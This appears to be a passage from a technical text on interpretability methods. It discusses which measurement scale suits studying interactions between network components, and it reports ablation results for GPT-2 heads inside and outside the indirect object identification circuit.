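The right scale depends on the question. Accuracy suits predicting how many answers an edit will make wrong. For studying how a network combines two signals, the margin between the scores of competing answers is usually better, because a language model's components add their outputs together before the final scores, though later nonlinear steps can still produce interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the interaction between a unit and the rest of the network is zero if their effects on the chosen score simply add up. The interaction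 also tends to be small when the original and alternative inputs are very similar, so the choice of alternative input matters as well as the scale.

Some interactions do not depend on the choice between such scales. Vaidyanathan and colleagues divided GPT-2's 144 heads into the 26 in the circuit for indirect object identification and the 118 outside it. Ablating the outside heads lowered the margin by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been ablated. This reversal would remain under any rescaling that preserves the order of the average margins. With the circuit ablated, the outside heads were harmful on most prompt pairs. For 860 of the 1,000 pairs, ablating every head did less damage than ablating the circuit alone.
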